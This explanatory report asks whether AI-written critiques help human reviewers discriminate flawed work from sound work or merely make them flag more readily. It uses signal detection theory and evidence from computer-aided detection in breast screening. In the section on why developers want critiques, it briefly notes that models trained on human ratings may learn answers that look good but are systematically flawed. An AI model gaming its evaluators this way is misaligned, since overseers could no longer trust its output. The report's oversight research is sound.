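# Do AI Critiques Help Reviewers Judge Better, or Only Flag More?

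## How can a reviewer find more errors without judging any better?

An AI critique is a comment written by an AI model that names a possible flaw in a piece of work, such as a summary, a factual answer or a computer program. Often an AI model wrote the work too. A person reads the work and the critique, then either flags the work as flawed or lets it pass. Reviewers who have critiques tend to report more flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) asked people to find flaws in short summaries, and those who had a model's critiques found about 50% more.

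When reviewers find more errors with AI critiques, the critiques may have helped them tell flawed work from sound work. Or the critiques may have made them readier to object to everything, in which case they would catch more real errors simply by objecting more often. The number of flaws found can be the same either way. Telling these explanations apart also requires measuring the share of sound work that reviewers wrongly flag. Signal detection theory provides a way to combine the two measures. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception and later to juries, factory inspection and medical diagnosis. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using it to study how well people catch errors in AI output.

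### Why AI developers want critiques

Developers train many language models on human ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, paid raters compare several answers from a model. Developers train a separate "reward model" to predict the ratings, then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. This depends on raters noticing what is wrong with an answer. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI called that dependence a fundamental limitation of the method in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), and expected that models would soon produce work that even seasoned experts cannot reliably assess. If raters overlook a kind of error, training does nothing to discourage it. Saunders and colleagues warned that a model might then learn to give answers that look good but are systematically flawed.

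Critiques can help because confirming an error that someone else has named is usually easier than finding it. In one example from McAleese and colleagues, a program was supposed to open files only inside a particular folder, and it tested whether the file's path began with the folder's name. The critic model pointed out that a different folder with a similar name would pass the test. A rater who would never have thought of this can check it quickly.

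Critiques are used to check finished work as well as to inform ratings for training. This checking is difficult in some fields, and in others there is too much of it. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses the fact-checking of AI output as its test case because people already find it difficult. In programming, AI systems write code faster than people can check it thoroughly, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI runs an AI reviewer on every proposed change to its own code, and by October 2025 the same system was handling more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

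A critique is a claim that may be wrong. Saunders and colleagues designed their critic to criticize even perfect answers, and used separate scores to estimate whether an answer deserved criticism and whether the criticism was good. McAleese and colleagues found that longer critiques tend to cover more real problems but are also more likely to contain invented bugs and petty complaints. So a reviewer with critiques will also read objections to sound work, and the critiques' value depends partly on how the reviewer handles those objections.

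### Two curves and a cut-off

Suppose a reviewer checks many items. Some are flawed, meaning they contain a real error, and the rest are sound. The reviewer forms an impression of how likely each item is to contain an error, and the theory treats that impression as a single number, the strength of the evidence for a flaw. Flawed items produce higher numbers on average. But the reviewer may barely notice a subtle mistake in tidy prose, or may suspect a correct solution because it is written in an odd way, so the numbers vary within each group. If we draw each group's numbers as a bell curve, the two curves overlap.

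The overlap is why the reviewer cannot be right every time. Somewhere on the scale the reviewer has a cut-off, the criterion, and flags every item whose evidence exceeds it. Four outcomes follow:

| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed item | hit | miss |
| Sound item | false alarm | correct pass |

The hit rate, H, is the share of flawed items that the reviewer flags, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound items they flag. These two rates fully describe the reviewer's performance, since the miss rate is 1 − H and the rate of correct passes is 1 − F.

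If a reviewer becomes more suspicious but learns nothing new about the work, the criterion moves down the scale. More of the flawed curve then lies above it, which raises the hit rate, but so does more of the sound curve, which raises the false-alarm rate. A stricter reviewer, who needs more evidence before flagging, lowers both rates. A reviewer who gets better at telling flawed work from sound work reduces the overlap between the curves. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) point out in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, a standard primer, that only a smaller overlap can raise the hit rate and lower the false-alarm rate together.

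For any given overlap, the possible pairs of H and F form a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of flawed items and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. With the same ability but a much stricter criterion, the reviewer would catch 29% and wrongly flag 5%. A laxer criterion would give 76% and 35%, and a very lax one 86% and 50%. All four pairs lie on the same ROC curve. Better discrimination means moving to a higher curve, where the reviewer catches more flawed items at the same false-alarm rate.

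### Measuring discrimination and criterion

Two formulas turn H and F into separate measures of ability and readiness to flag:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. The criterion c is the distance of the cut-off from the neutral point halfway between the peaks. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards letting work pass, and a negative c means the reviewer leans towards flagging it.

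The function z(p), which any spreadsheet can compute, gives the point on a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that has a share p of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below the mean, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the mean, so z(0.84) is roughly 1 and, by symmetry, z(0.16) is roughly −1.

The reviewer with H = 0.60 and F = 0.20 illustrates where the formulas come from. Suppose the average sound item is at 0 on the evidence scale. This reviewer flags 20% of sound items, so 20% of the sound curve lies above the cut-off, which puts the cut-off at 0.84. The reviewer also flags 60% of flawed items, so 60% of the flawed curve lies above the same cut-off, which puts the average flawed item 0.25 higher, at 1.09. The distance between the two averages is d′. The neutral point is halfway between them, at about 0.55, and c is the cut-off's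 distance above that point, 0.29.

A d′ of 0 means the reviewer cannot tell flawed work from sound work at all, and researchers usually treat 4 as the ceiling. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier laboratory work in which expert radiologists separated abnormal from normal mammograms with a d′ of 1.9 when they could look freely, and 1.14 when they saw each image for half a second.

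The formulas assume bell-shaped curves of equal width. If the widths differ, d′ changes as the criterion moves, which is a problem for study design.

### The same gain from two different causes

Suppose the reviewer now receives AI critiques, and the hit rate rises from 0.60 to 0.75. The false-alarm rate decides what that means. (The numbers are constructed for the purpose.)

| Reviewer | H | F | d′ | c |
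|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| With critiques, flags more readily | 0.75 | 0.35 | 1.06 | −0.14 |
| With critiques, discriminates better | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.08 |

In the middle row the reviewer catches 15 more of every 100 flawed items and wrongly flags 15 more of every 100 sound ones. Discrimination has hardly changed. The reviewer has slid along the old ROC curve, and a request to be more suspicious could have done as much. In the bottom row the extra hits cost no extra false alarms, and d′ rises by about 40%. (The criterion c falls a little there as well, even though the reviewer flags sound work exactly as often as before. The flawed curve has moved further away, and the neutral point from which c counts has moved with it.)

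A study that gives reviewers only flawed items, or reports only the flaws they found, would show a rise from 60 to 75 in both cases, so the two could not be distinguished however many people took part.

Stanislaw and Todorov list accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, among the measures that mix a reviewer's ability with readiness to flag, along with the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the difference between those two rates. With equal numbers of flawed and sound items, accuracy does sort these three rows correctly, at 70%, 70% and 77.5%, but only because the criteria happen to be close to neutral. If the unaided reviewer became so suspicious that the hit rate rose to 95% while d′ stayed at 1.09, the false-alarm rate would rise to 71% and accuracy would fall to 62%, even though the reviewer could still tell flawed work from sound work equally well.

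The same confusion lasted for decades in research on vigilance, the ability to keep watching for rare events. People on watch catch fewer targets as time passes, and researchers commonly took this as fading attention, a fall in d′. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) object in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion would produce the same decline. Many of the standard tasks draw too few false alarms to tell which of the two happened. A study of reviewing therefore needs sound items that are tricky enough for people to sometimes flag them.

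### Two meanings of "sensitivity"

Much of the literature calls d′ "sensitivity". In medicine, the word means the hit rate, the share of sick patients whom a test or a doctor picks up. It is paired with "specificity", the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, which is one minus the false-alarm rate. The two meanings of sensitivity need to be kept apart here because a reviewer who only flags more readily gains sensitivity in the medical sense but does not raise d′.

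Sometimes one article uses "sensitivity" in both senses. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* (Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues, 2018) uses it for the share of a medical practice's cancer patients whom its doctors had referred urgently, and also as another name for d′. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* avoids the clash by keeping "sensitivity" for the hit rate and calling d′ "diagnostic discrimination". From here on, this report calls d′ "discrimination", keeps the term "hit rate", and doesn't use "sensitivity". Machine-learning researchers call the hit rate "recall", which in breast screening means calling a woman back for more tests.

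### Readiness to flag does move by itself

The middle row of the example matters because people's criteria differ a good deal, even among professionals doing the same job. Kostopoulou and colleagues gave 216 family doctors in England 44 short descriptions of patients who might have lung cancer. Under British guidelines, half of the patients warranted urgent referral. The doctors referred 46% of those who needed it and correctly did not refer 77% of the rest. Their average discrimination was modest (d′ = 0.77), and it ranged from below zero to 1.91.

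The researchers then compared these scores with the records of the practices where the doctors worked. Doctors from practices where a high share of urgent referrals turned out to be cancer had stricter criteria but no better discrimination. They avoided false alarms by referring less. Likewise, the share of a reviewer's flags that are correct can't show on its own whether AI critiques improve judgement, because it can rise when the reviewer becomes choosier about what to flag.

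AI advice can shift the criterion too. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, while others saw a recommendation prepared with GPT-4 that was right 70% of the time. The recommendation lowered the criterion for saying "present" by 0.19 on its own and by 0.34 with an explanation. Neither discrimination nor overall accuracy differed significantly between the groups. People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their knowledge did not affect where they set the criterion.

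That is close to the middle row, with two reservations. Each person judged only 20 sets, so the experiment could have missed a modest real change in d′. It also tested recommendations, which are verdicts, rather than critiques, which are arguments that a specific fault exists. However, the recommendation with an explanation, the closest thing to a critique in the experiment, shifted the criterion most, which may suggest that critiques would shift it too.

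Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a starker pattern with AI models as reviewers. Five models judged restaurant recommendations that were either correct or contained one planted error, and the evidence that exposed the error was always shown. The researchers varied how detailed an account of its origins came with each recommendation, and whether each piece of evidence named the restaurant it described. As the account grew more detailed, the hit rate rose only from 99.3% to 100%, but one model's false-alarm rate on correct recommendations climbed from 58% to 96%. Naming the restaurant on each piece of evidence cut such false alarms sharply but did not end them. Two Anthropic models barely changed, so the effect depends on the reviewer. The experiment gives a reason not to rely on hit rates alone when assessing human reviewers. It is not evidence of how they respond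 to criticism, because it tested only AI models and the added text argued in favour of the work.

### When readier flagging is worth having

None of this makes a lower criterion a bad thing. If misses are expensive and flaws common, a reviewer ought to flag on slight evidence, and critiques that push a cautious reviewer in that direction do some good even if d′ stays where it was. The theory gives the best position. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, state the rule for a person working without an aid in terms of a ratio, β. With costs in place of their payoffs, it is

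β = (share of sound items ÷ share of flawed items) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

where each cost is the loss compared with deciding correctly. Locke and Robinson (2021), in *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory*, convert β into the best criterion for a given level of discrimination:

best c = ln β ÷ d′

Say a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. If 20 items in every 100 are flawed, β is (80 ÷ 20) × (1 ÷ 10) = 0.4. Its natural logarithm is −0.92, and for a reviewer with a d′ of 1.09 the best criterion is −0.84. The unaided reviewer, at 0.29, is far too slow to flag. If only 5 in 100 are flawed, β is 1.9 and the best criterion is 0.59, so the same reviewer already flags too readily. Counting each false alarm as one unit of cost and each miss as ten, the three reviewers in the example would run up these totals per 100 items:

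| Reviewer | 20 of 100 flawed | 5 of 100 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 96 | 39 |
| With critiques, flags more readily | 78 | 46 |
| With critiques, discriminates better | 66 | 32 |

Flagging more readily lowers the total cost in the left-hand column and raises it in the right-hand one. Because both rates rose by the same 15 points in this example, the shift saves money whenever β is below 1, which at these costs means whenever more than one item in eleven is flawed. Better discrimination lowers the total cost in both columns. An experiment in which half the items are flawed can therefore make flagging more readily look worthwhile even when reviewers discriminate no better, and the savings may disappear in a workplace where flaws are rare.

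People also tend not to move their criterion far enough. Locke and Robinson note that observers commonly settle between the neutral point and the best one. So when missing an error would do serious harm, many reviewers will flag too little, and pushing them to flag more corrects this.

The harm from a false alarm also depends on how the critiques are used. Trębacz and colleagues tolerate many false alarms from the automatic checks they use while training a model to write code, in order to catch as many mistakes as possible. They accept fewer from the reviewer that comments on engineers' work, even if it misses more bugs, because people stop using a noisy tool. To decide whether a comment is worth making, they weigh the expected benefit of catching a real bug against the expected harm of a false alarm and the time a person spends checking the comment, whether or not it is right.

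Kostopoulou and colleagues observe that instructions, mandates and incentives can all shift a person's readiness to flag, while discrimination improves only with better evidence. If reviewers need only a lower criterion, a line in their instructions might lower it as some critiques do, and nobody would have to read the critiques.

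## What happened when radiologists were given computer prompts?

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-ray images doctors use to screen women for breast cancer. Each mark, or prompt, shows where a problem may be but includes no argument that the problem is real. Radiologists in the United States began using CAD in 1998 and eventually used it for most of the country's screening. Cancer registries later recorded which women had cancer, so researchers could calculate hit rates and false-alarm rates from hundreds of thousands of real decisions.

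Here, a mammogram is flawed if it comes from a woman with cancer and sound otherwise. A radiologist flags a mammogram by recalling the woman for more tests. In the main American studies, only about 5 in every 1,000 mammograms came from women with cancer, so nearly all recalls were false alarms, and the recall rate (the share of all women recalled) was close to the false-alarm rate.

### Read first, then look at the marks

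The software searched a digital copy of the image for patterns typical of cancer, mainly tiny specks of calcium and denser patches of tissue. It was better at finding the specks. Clinics that still used film had to scan it first. The software placed up to four marks on an average screening examination, so the great majority of marks were false alarms.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first system, the ImageChecker M1000, on 26 June 1998. The approval order described a system that draws attention to parts of the image only after the radiologist has finished a first reading. The FDA required the same sequence for a rival product, the MammoReader, in January 2002. According to *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, a review of the technology, radiologists also must not drop a finding of their own because the software left it unmarked.

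A radiologist who follows these rules can add recalls after seeing the CAD marks but cannot cancel any. An added recall may catch a cancer the radiologist had overlooked, or it may be unnecessary. As long as the first reading is as careful as it would have been without CAD, the hit rate and the false-alarm rate can each only rise or stay the same.

Timothy Freer and Michael Ulissey tested CAD in Texas on 12,860 women. Critics of later, less favourable research often cite their study. Radiologists found 41 cancers on their own and 8 more with CAD, an increase of 19.5%. The recall rate rose from 6.5% to 7.7%, or about 19 extra recalls for each extra cancer. The radiologists dismissed 97.4% of the marks. If radiologists who catch 41 of 49 cancers simply recalled women on weaker evidence until the recall rate reached 7.7%, they would find only one or two more, so the marks seem to have helped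 them distinguish cancers from harmless findings. However, studies of this kind give each image a second look, and a second look without marks might have found some of the same cancers. Radiologists who know that marks are coming may also read less carefully the first time.

Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, started paying for CAD in 2001. Among older women, the share of mammograms read with CAD rose from 3.6% that year to 60.5% in 2006, Yee reported in *Breast CAD's effectiveness questioned again in new study*, on the radiology news site AuntMinnie. By 2015, CAD was used on more than 90% of all US mammograms, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The Hospitalist's *Benefit of Second "Pair of Eyes" Small* (2011) reprinted part of an editorial by the biostatistician Donald Berry, who attributed CAD's popularity partly to money (Medicare paid $16.50 per use in 2008) and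 partly to manufacturers building it into new digital equipment. Berry added that radiologists found the marks comforting, perhaps wrongly, and could point to them if a patient sued.

### More recalls at seven facilities

In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of computer-aided detection (CAD) in mammography. The National Cancer Institute, in *Mammogram Study Evaluates Computer-Aided Detection*, called it the first large-scale study of how well CAD works in the clinic. The researchers followed 222,135 women at 43 facilities in Washington, New Hampshire and Colorado from 1998 to 2002. They linked 429,345 mammograms to cancer registries and treated a mammogram as showing cancer if the woman was diagnosed within a year. Thirty-six of the facilities never used CAD. The other seven adopted it partway through, so the researchers could compare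 those facilities before and after.

Specificity at the seven facilities fell from 90.2% to 87.2%. In terms of false alarms, and with d′ and c calculated from the published rates, the results were:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven facilities before CAD | 80.4% | 9.8% | 2.15 | 0.22 |
| The same seven with CAD | 84.0% | 12.8% | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| 36 facilities that never used CAD | 83.7% | 10.8% | 2.22 | 0.13 |

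With computer prompts, radiologists were hardly any better or worse at distinguishing cases with disease from cases without it, but they needed less evidence to flag a case. The radiologists at the seven facilities started out stricter than their colleagues elsewhere and ended up laxer, so a drift towards the average can't fully explain the change.

The extra false alarms raised the recall rate from 10.1% to 13.2%. Biopsies, in which a doctor removes tissue for testing, rose by 19.7%, from 14.7 to 17.6 per 1,000 mammograms. Radiologists found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, up from 4.15, a difference well within chance. Fenton's team estimated that CAD led to about 157 recalls and 15 biopsies for each additional cancer, assuming that the increase in detection was real. The raw before-and-after rates look worse, with 31 more recalls per 1,000 mammograms for 0.05 more cancers.

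Chance cannot plausibly explain the rise in false alarms, but the evidence on hits is much weaker. Only 156 women with cancer had mammograms read with CAD, and the rise in the hit rate was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the hit rate with CAD runs from 77% to 89%, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.9 to 2.4, so the study could have missed a useful improvement or a real loss. Fenton's team calculated that a convincing test of the hit rate would need about 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD.

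### Why the ROC analysis found harm

Fenton and colleagues found that discrimination was worse with CAD. They measured it by the area under a fitted ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen mammogram with cancer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen one without. The area was 0.919 without CAD and 0.871 with it, a significant drop. By contrast, the d′ values in the table would correspond to an area of about 0.94 both before and after CAD if the evidence curves had equal widths.

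The d′ values are based only on the yes-or-no decision to recall a woman, while the ROC analysis used radiologists' graded assessments, such as "negative", "additional imaging needed" and "highly suggestive of cancer". The ROC analysis also compared readings with CAD against all readings without it, at all 43 facilities, and adjusted for differences in the women, the radiologists and the facilities.

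The adjustment probably does not account for the drop in ROC area. Fenton's team also published adjusted effects on the recall decision alone. Applied to the rates before CAD, these give a d′ of 2.16, again almost no change. The grades are a likelier explanation. Suppose CAD led radiologists to give more cancers the cautious grade that asks for additional images, and fewer the highest grade. The hit rate would stay the same because they would recall the same women, but the grades would separate cancers from healthy tissue less well, so the area would shrink. A fitted ROC curve also covers false-alarm rates far above those at which anyone works. The change in the hit and false-alarm rates is more direct evidence about recall decisions, and it looks like a shift in criterion.

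### New users and different readers

The 2007 paper set off a fierce dispute. Yee (2008), in *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*, recounted critics' complaints that only seven facilities had used CAD, that they had read only 7% of the mammograms with it, and that different radiologists had read with and without it. The last complaint applies more to the comparison across all 43 facilities than to the comparison within the seven that adopted CAD, where the mix of radiologists and patients stayed similar.

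One test reading avoids it altogether.

In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read the same 120 mammograms with and without CAD. A radiologist had originally passed 31 of the mammograms as clear, but the women's cancers emerged before their next screening. With CAD, the hit rate rose from 32% to 42% and the false-alarm rate from 17% to 24%. Discrimination stayed at about 0.5, while the criterion c fell from 0.71 to 0.45, meaning the radiologists needed less evidence to recall a woman. All 19 recalled more women with CAD. The cases were unusually hard and were read in a test setting, but differences between staff or patients cannot explain the shift.

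The objection that readers need time to learn to use the marks is harder to dismiss. The readers in Fenton's study had read an average of only 821 mammograms with CAD. When the researchers left out the first three months at each facility, the loss of specificity was slightly larger, but three months is not long. *Impact of computer-aided detection prompts on screening mammography*, a British assessment by Taylor, Champness and colleagues, did not make a case for adopting CAD, but it did suggest that readers might use prompts better if they had longer to get used to them.

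Fenton's team answered the complaint about numbers in 2011 with a second study, of 1.6 million film mammograms from 684,956 women at 90 facilities. Twenty-five of the facilities had adopted CAD and used it for an average of 28 months. According to The Hospitalist, the odds of correctly clearing a woman without cancer fell (odds ratio 0.87, where 1 means no difference), and the odds of catching a cancer rose slightly but not significantly (1.06). Yee (2011) reports in *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* that the false-alarm rate typically rose from 8% to 9%. If radiologists caught about 80% of cancers beforehand, as in the 2007 study, d′ fell from roughly 2.25 to 2.22 and c from 0.28 to 0.23, which is the same pattern on a smaller scale.

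### Cancers that the studies could not count

Levman (2013), in *Test Sensitivity in the Computer-Aided Detection of Breast Cancer*, argues that both of Fenton's studies understated CAD's effect on the hit rate. Radiologists miss some cancers that are visible on a mammogram, and nobody finds them until the next screening, more than a year later. The researchers would count such a mammogram as correctly cleared. CAD may turn some of these misses into hits, but the figures for the period without CAD do not count them as misses.

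Levman gives the example of a clinic that finds 800 cancers a year by screening, while another 200 are discovered soon after a clear mammogram. The measured hit rate is 80%. CAD then helps the clinic find 100 cancers that would otherwise have been found at a later screening, and the measured rate becomes 900 out of 1,100, or 81.8%. If those 100 had counted as misses before CAD, the starting rate would have been 800 out of 1,100, or 72.7%. The true gain is therefore about nine percentage points, but a study would report less than two.

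This could change the conclusion about discrimination. If the hit rate rose from 72.7% without CAD to 81.8% with it, and the false-alarm rates were those from 2007, d′ would rise from 1.90 to 2.04, although c would still fall from 0.34 to 0.11. But Levman's hypothetical clinic finds 12.5% more cancers in its first year with CAD, while Fenton's seven facilities, which had used CAD for 18 months on average, found about 1% more. The margin of error includes a 12.5% gain, so the objection weakens the case that CAD left discrimination unchanged, but it doesn't show that CAD improved discrimination.

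There is also a dispute over whether finding ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) should count as a hit. DCIS is an early growth that may turn into invasive cancer or may never do harm, and doctors cannot tell which cases will progress. It often shows up as the calcium specks that CAD is good at marking. At the seven facilities in the 2007 study, DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of cancers found. In the 2011 study, the odds of catching an invasive cancer were slightly lower with CAD (odds ratio 0.96), so the small apparent gain in detection depended on including DCIS.

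Fenton's team studied this further in 2013, using Medicare records of 163,099 women aged 67 to 89. Women screened at sites with CAD had 17% higher odds of a DCIS diagnosis and no difference in invasive cancer overall. The invasive cancers were slightly more often at the earliest stage (odds ratio 1.06) and slightly less often at later ones (0.92). Levman took the additional DCIS in the earlier studies as a sign that CAD was catching disease sooner. Fenton told Yee that treating DCIS in a woman in her 40s was likely to prevent a later invasive cancer, but that the benefit for an 80-year-old was questionable. Calculating d′ can't settle whether the additional DCIS diagnoses are useful, because someone must first decide which findings are worth detecting.

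### Studies with a different result

Fenton's 2007 and 2011 studies broadly showed more recalls with CAD and no clear gain in cancers found, but these results describe only part of the record on CAD.

David Gur and colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh found almost no change in recalls with CAD. In 2004 they compared 56,432 mammograms that 24 radiologists had read without CAD and 59,139 that the same group had read with it. The recall rate was 11.39% without CAD and 11.40% with it. The radiologists found 3.49 cancers per 1,000 mammograms without CAD and 3.55 with it. Gur's team did not report how many cancers the radiologists missed, so d′ cannot be calculated. The confidence interval for the change in cancers found ran from an 11% fall to a 19% rise, so the data are consistent with a gain nearly as large as Freer and Ulissey's.

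Matthew Gromet, by contrast, reported a large gain in 2008. His practice in Charlotte, North Carolina, had two radiologists read each mammogram until 2003, when it switched to one radiologist with CAD. Gromet compared the first reader's results on 112,413 double-read mammograms with the single reader's results on 118,808 mammograms read with CAD. The same nine radiologists read both sets, and each had read over 13,000 mammograms with CAD on average. The recall rate rose only from 10.2% to 10.6%, while the hit rate rose from 81.4% to 90.4%. These figures imply that d′ rose from 2.18 to 2.57.

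Yet the radiologists found hardly any more cancers with CAD, 4.20 per 1,000 women compared with 4.12. Most of the rise in the hit rate came from a drop in known misses. Under double reading, a cancer that the first reader missed and the second caught counted as a miss for the first. With CAD, there was no second reader to catch such misses. The published rates imply about 5.1 known cancers per 1,000 women in the double-read group and 4.6 in the CAD group. If both groups really had 5.1, the hit rate with CAD was about 83% and d′ about 2.2, almost the same as without it. The CAD group may have had fewer cancers, since years of double reading could have found some of them early. Gromet's figures therefore don't establish a real improvement, though they are compatible with one.

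### CAD against a second human reader

In Britain two people normally read each mammogram. Fiona Gilbert of the University of Aberdeen led a trial, CADET II, that tested whether computer-aided detection (CAD) could replace one of them. It was published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). The team randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both. Most of them, 28,204 women, received both, so the two methods could be compared on the same images. Double reading found 199 of the cancers in this group, and single reading with CAD found 198. The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with CAD, a small but statistically significant difference.

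The reported rates give a d′ of 3.10 for double reading and 3.00 for the single reader with CAD, with criteria of 0.39 and 0.37. Both values of d′ are too high in absolute terms because the calculation includes only the 227 cancers that at least one method found, and leaves out any that both missed. Both methods found 170 of the 227, double reading alone found 29, and the single reader with CAD alone found 28.

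AuntMinnie's *NEJM study finds single reading with mammo CAD matches double reading* (2008) reported that CAD had fared much better than in Fenton's study, but the two studies made different comparisons. Gilbert's team had no group of single readers working without CAD, so concluding that the marks helped requires assuming that one unaided reader would have done worse than two. That assumption is reasonable and earlier research supported it, but the trial did not test it.

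Researchers who pooled the studies also disagreed. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts's *Computer aids and human second reading as interventions in screening mammography* combined ten comparisons of single reading with and without CAD, and seventeen comparisons of double reading with single reading.

Taylor and Potts (2008), in *Two systematic reviews to compare effects of double reading and computer-aided detection*, found that computer-aided detection (CAD) increased recalls without significantly increasing the number of cancers found. They found better evidence for a second human reader, especially when disagreements went to arbitration, which also reduced recalls. They cautioned that the effect on recalls varied considerably between studies. Chang, Nishikawa and Pesce (2008), in *Meta-Analysis of Computer-aided Detection in Screening Mammography and Independent Double Reading*, concluded that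 CAD and a second reader increased the number of cancers found by similar amounts, but that CAD added fewer recalls. The papers disagree partly because Chang and colleagues compared CAD with independent double reading, while Taylor and Potts preferred double reading with arbitration.

### A lower hit rate with CAD

By 2011 some radiologists considered the evidence out of date. Michael Linver, a radiologist in New Mexico, objected that Fenton's data ended in 2006 and that the technology had improved greatly since, as Yee, in *Breast CAD specialists respond to JNCI study*, reported. In 2015 Constance Lehman and colleagues met part of this objection with a study of digital mammograms only, from 2003 to 2009. It covered 323,973 women and 271 radiologists, who read 495,818 mammograms with CAD and 129,807 without. (The newer AI screening systems work differently and need separate evidence.)

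Lehman's team also compared readings by the 107 radiologists who had worked both ways, which reduces the problem of different readers:

| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All radiologists, without CAD | 87.3% | 8.6% | 2.51 | 0.11 |
| All radiologists, with CAD | 85.3% | 8.4% | 2.43 | 0.16 |
| The 107 who worked both ways, without CAD | 89.6% | 10.4% | 2.52 | 0.00 |
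| The 107 who worked both ways, with CAD | 83.3% | 9.3% | 2.29 | 0.18 |

Recalls did not rise with CAD. Across all radiologists, the differences were small and not significant, and with or without CAD, radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women. Among the 107 radiologists, the hit rate was significantly lower with CAD. Their criterion was stricter and their discrimination worse, whereas in the 2007 study the criterion had become laxer and discrimination had not changed. Excluding each radiologist's first year with CAD did not change the main results, so inexperience is not a good explanation.

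The result for the 107 radiologists needs some caution, as Lehman's team acknowledged. The team had not assigned mammograms to CAD at random, and radiologists may have used it more for difficult cases. The 107 read only 45,990 mammograms without CAD, which would include about 230 cancers at the study's overall rate. The women also differed, with non-Hispanic white women accounting for 83% of the mammograms read with CAD and 49% of those read without it. In *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, Fenton nevertheless thought the overall evidence strong enough to call on Congress to end Medicare's payments for CAD.

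If the fall in the hit rate is real, the marks cannot have caused it while radiologists read the images as carefully as before and looked at the marks only afterwards, as prescribed. Some may have looked at the marks first. Bonnie Rush, who runs a breast-imaging consultancy, told Yee that this was improper use and blamed it for unnecessary biopsies. Others may have kept to the order but searched less thoroughly, or let an unmarked spot pass, as laboratory studies of missing prompts also suggest. Wendie Berg of the University of Pittsburgh told Yee that radiologists may have grown complacent as CAD improved, and stopped following up the subtle masses that the software was poor at marking.

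## How does a prompt change a reviewer's decision?

When a radiologist reads mammograms with computer-aided detection (CAD), the d′ calculated from the recalls measures the discrimination of the radiologist and the software together. The software adds information of its own, so this d′ can rise even if the radiologist is no better at judging a mammogram than before. It rises because the radiologist shifts criterion, recalling more readily where the software has left a mark and less readily where it has not. Better discrimination by the pair can therefore result from a changed criterion, so the two are not strict alternatives.

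### Two cut-offs instead of one

D. E. Robinson and Robert Sorkin proposed this account in 1985 as the contingent-criterion model. *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) reports that it has become the standard model for aids that give yes-or-no verdicts. The aid first either flags an item or does not. The reviewer then forms an impression of the item as they would without the aid, but applies a low cut-off if the aid flagged it and a high one if it did not.

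Suppose that half the items are flawed and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm. The reviewer has a d′ of 1.10. The aid flags 70% of flawed items and 30% of sound ones, and its mistakes are independent of the reviewer's. The odds that an item is flawed start even, rise to 7 to 3 if the aid flags it, and fall to 3 to 7 if it doesn't.

When costs are equal, the ratio β, which sets the best criterion, is the odds that the item is sound. It is 0.43 for a flagged item and 2.33 for an unflagged one. Dividing the natural logarithm of β by d′ gives a best c of −0.77 after a flag and 0.77 without one. This reviewer's neutral point is 0.55 above the average sound item on the evidence scale, so the cut-off is −0.22 after a flag and 1.32 without one. The reviewer should therefore flag an average-looking sound item (at 0) if the aid has flagged it, and pass an average-looking flawed item (at 1.10) if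 the aid has not. *Calculating Optimal d′ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment, gives the general formulas for these steps.

With 1,000 flawed and 1,000 sound items, the results are:

| | Flawed items flagged | Sound items flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer alone, neutral criterion | 709 of 1,000 (71%) | 291 of 1,000 (29%) | 1.10 |
| Items the aid flagged | 635 of 700 (91%) | 176 of 300 (59%) | 1.10 |
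| Items the aid passed | 124 of 300 (41%) | 65 of 700 (9%) | 1.10 |
| Reviewer with aid, all items | 759 of 1,000 (76%) | 241 of 1,000 (24%) | 1.40 |

The reviewer catches 50 more flawed items and wrongly flags 50 fewer sound ones, but the reviewer's d′ is still 1.10 within each of the two piles the aid creates. The gain comes from how the aid sorts the items, because the reviewer applies the low cut-off to 700 of the flawed items but only 300 of the sound ones.

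If flaws are rare or misses are worse than false alarms, both cut-offs move but stay the same distance apart. In the earlier case, where 5 in 100 items are flawed and a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-offs would be about 0.36 and 1.90.

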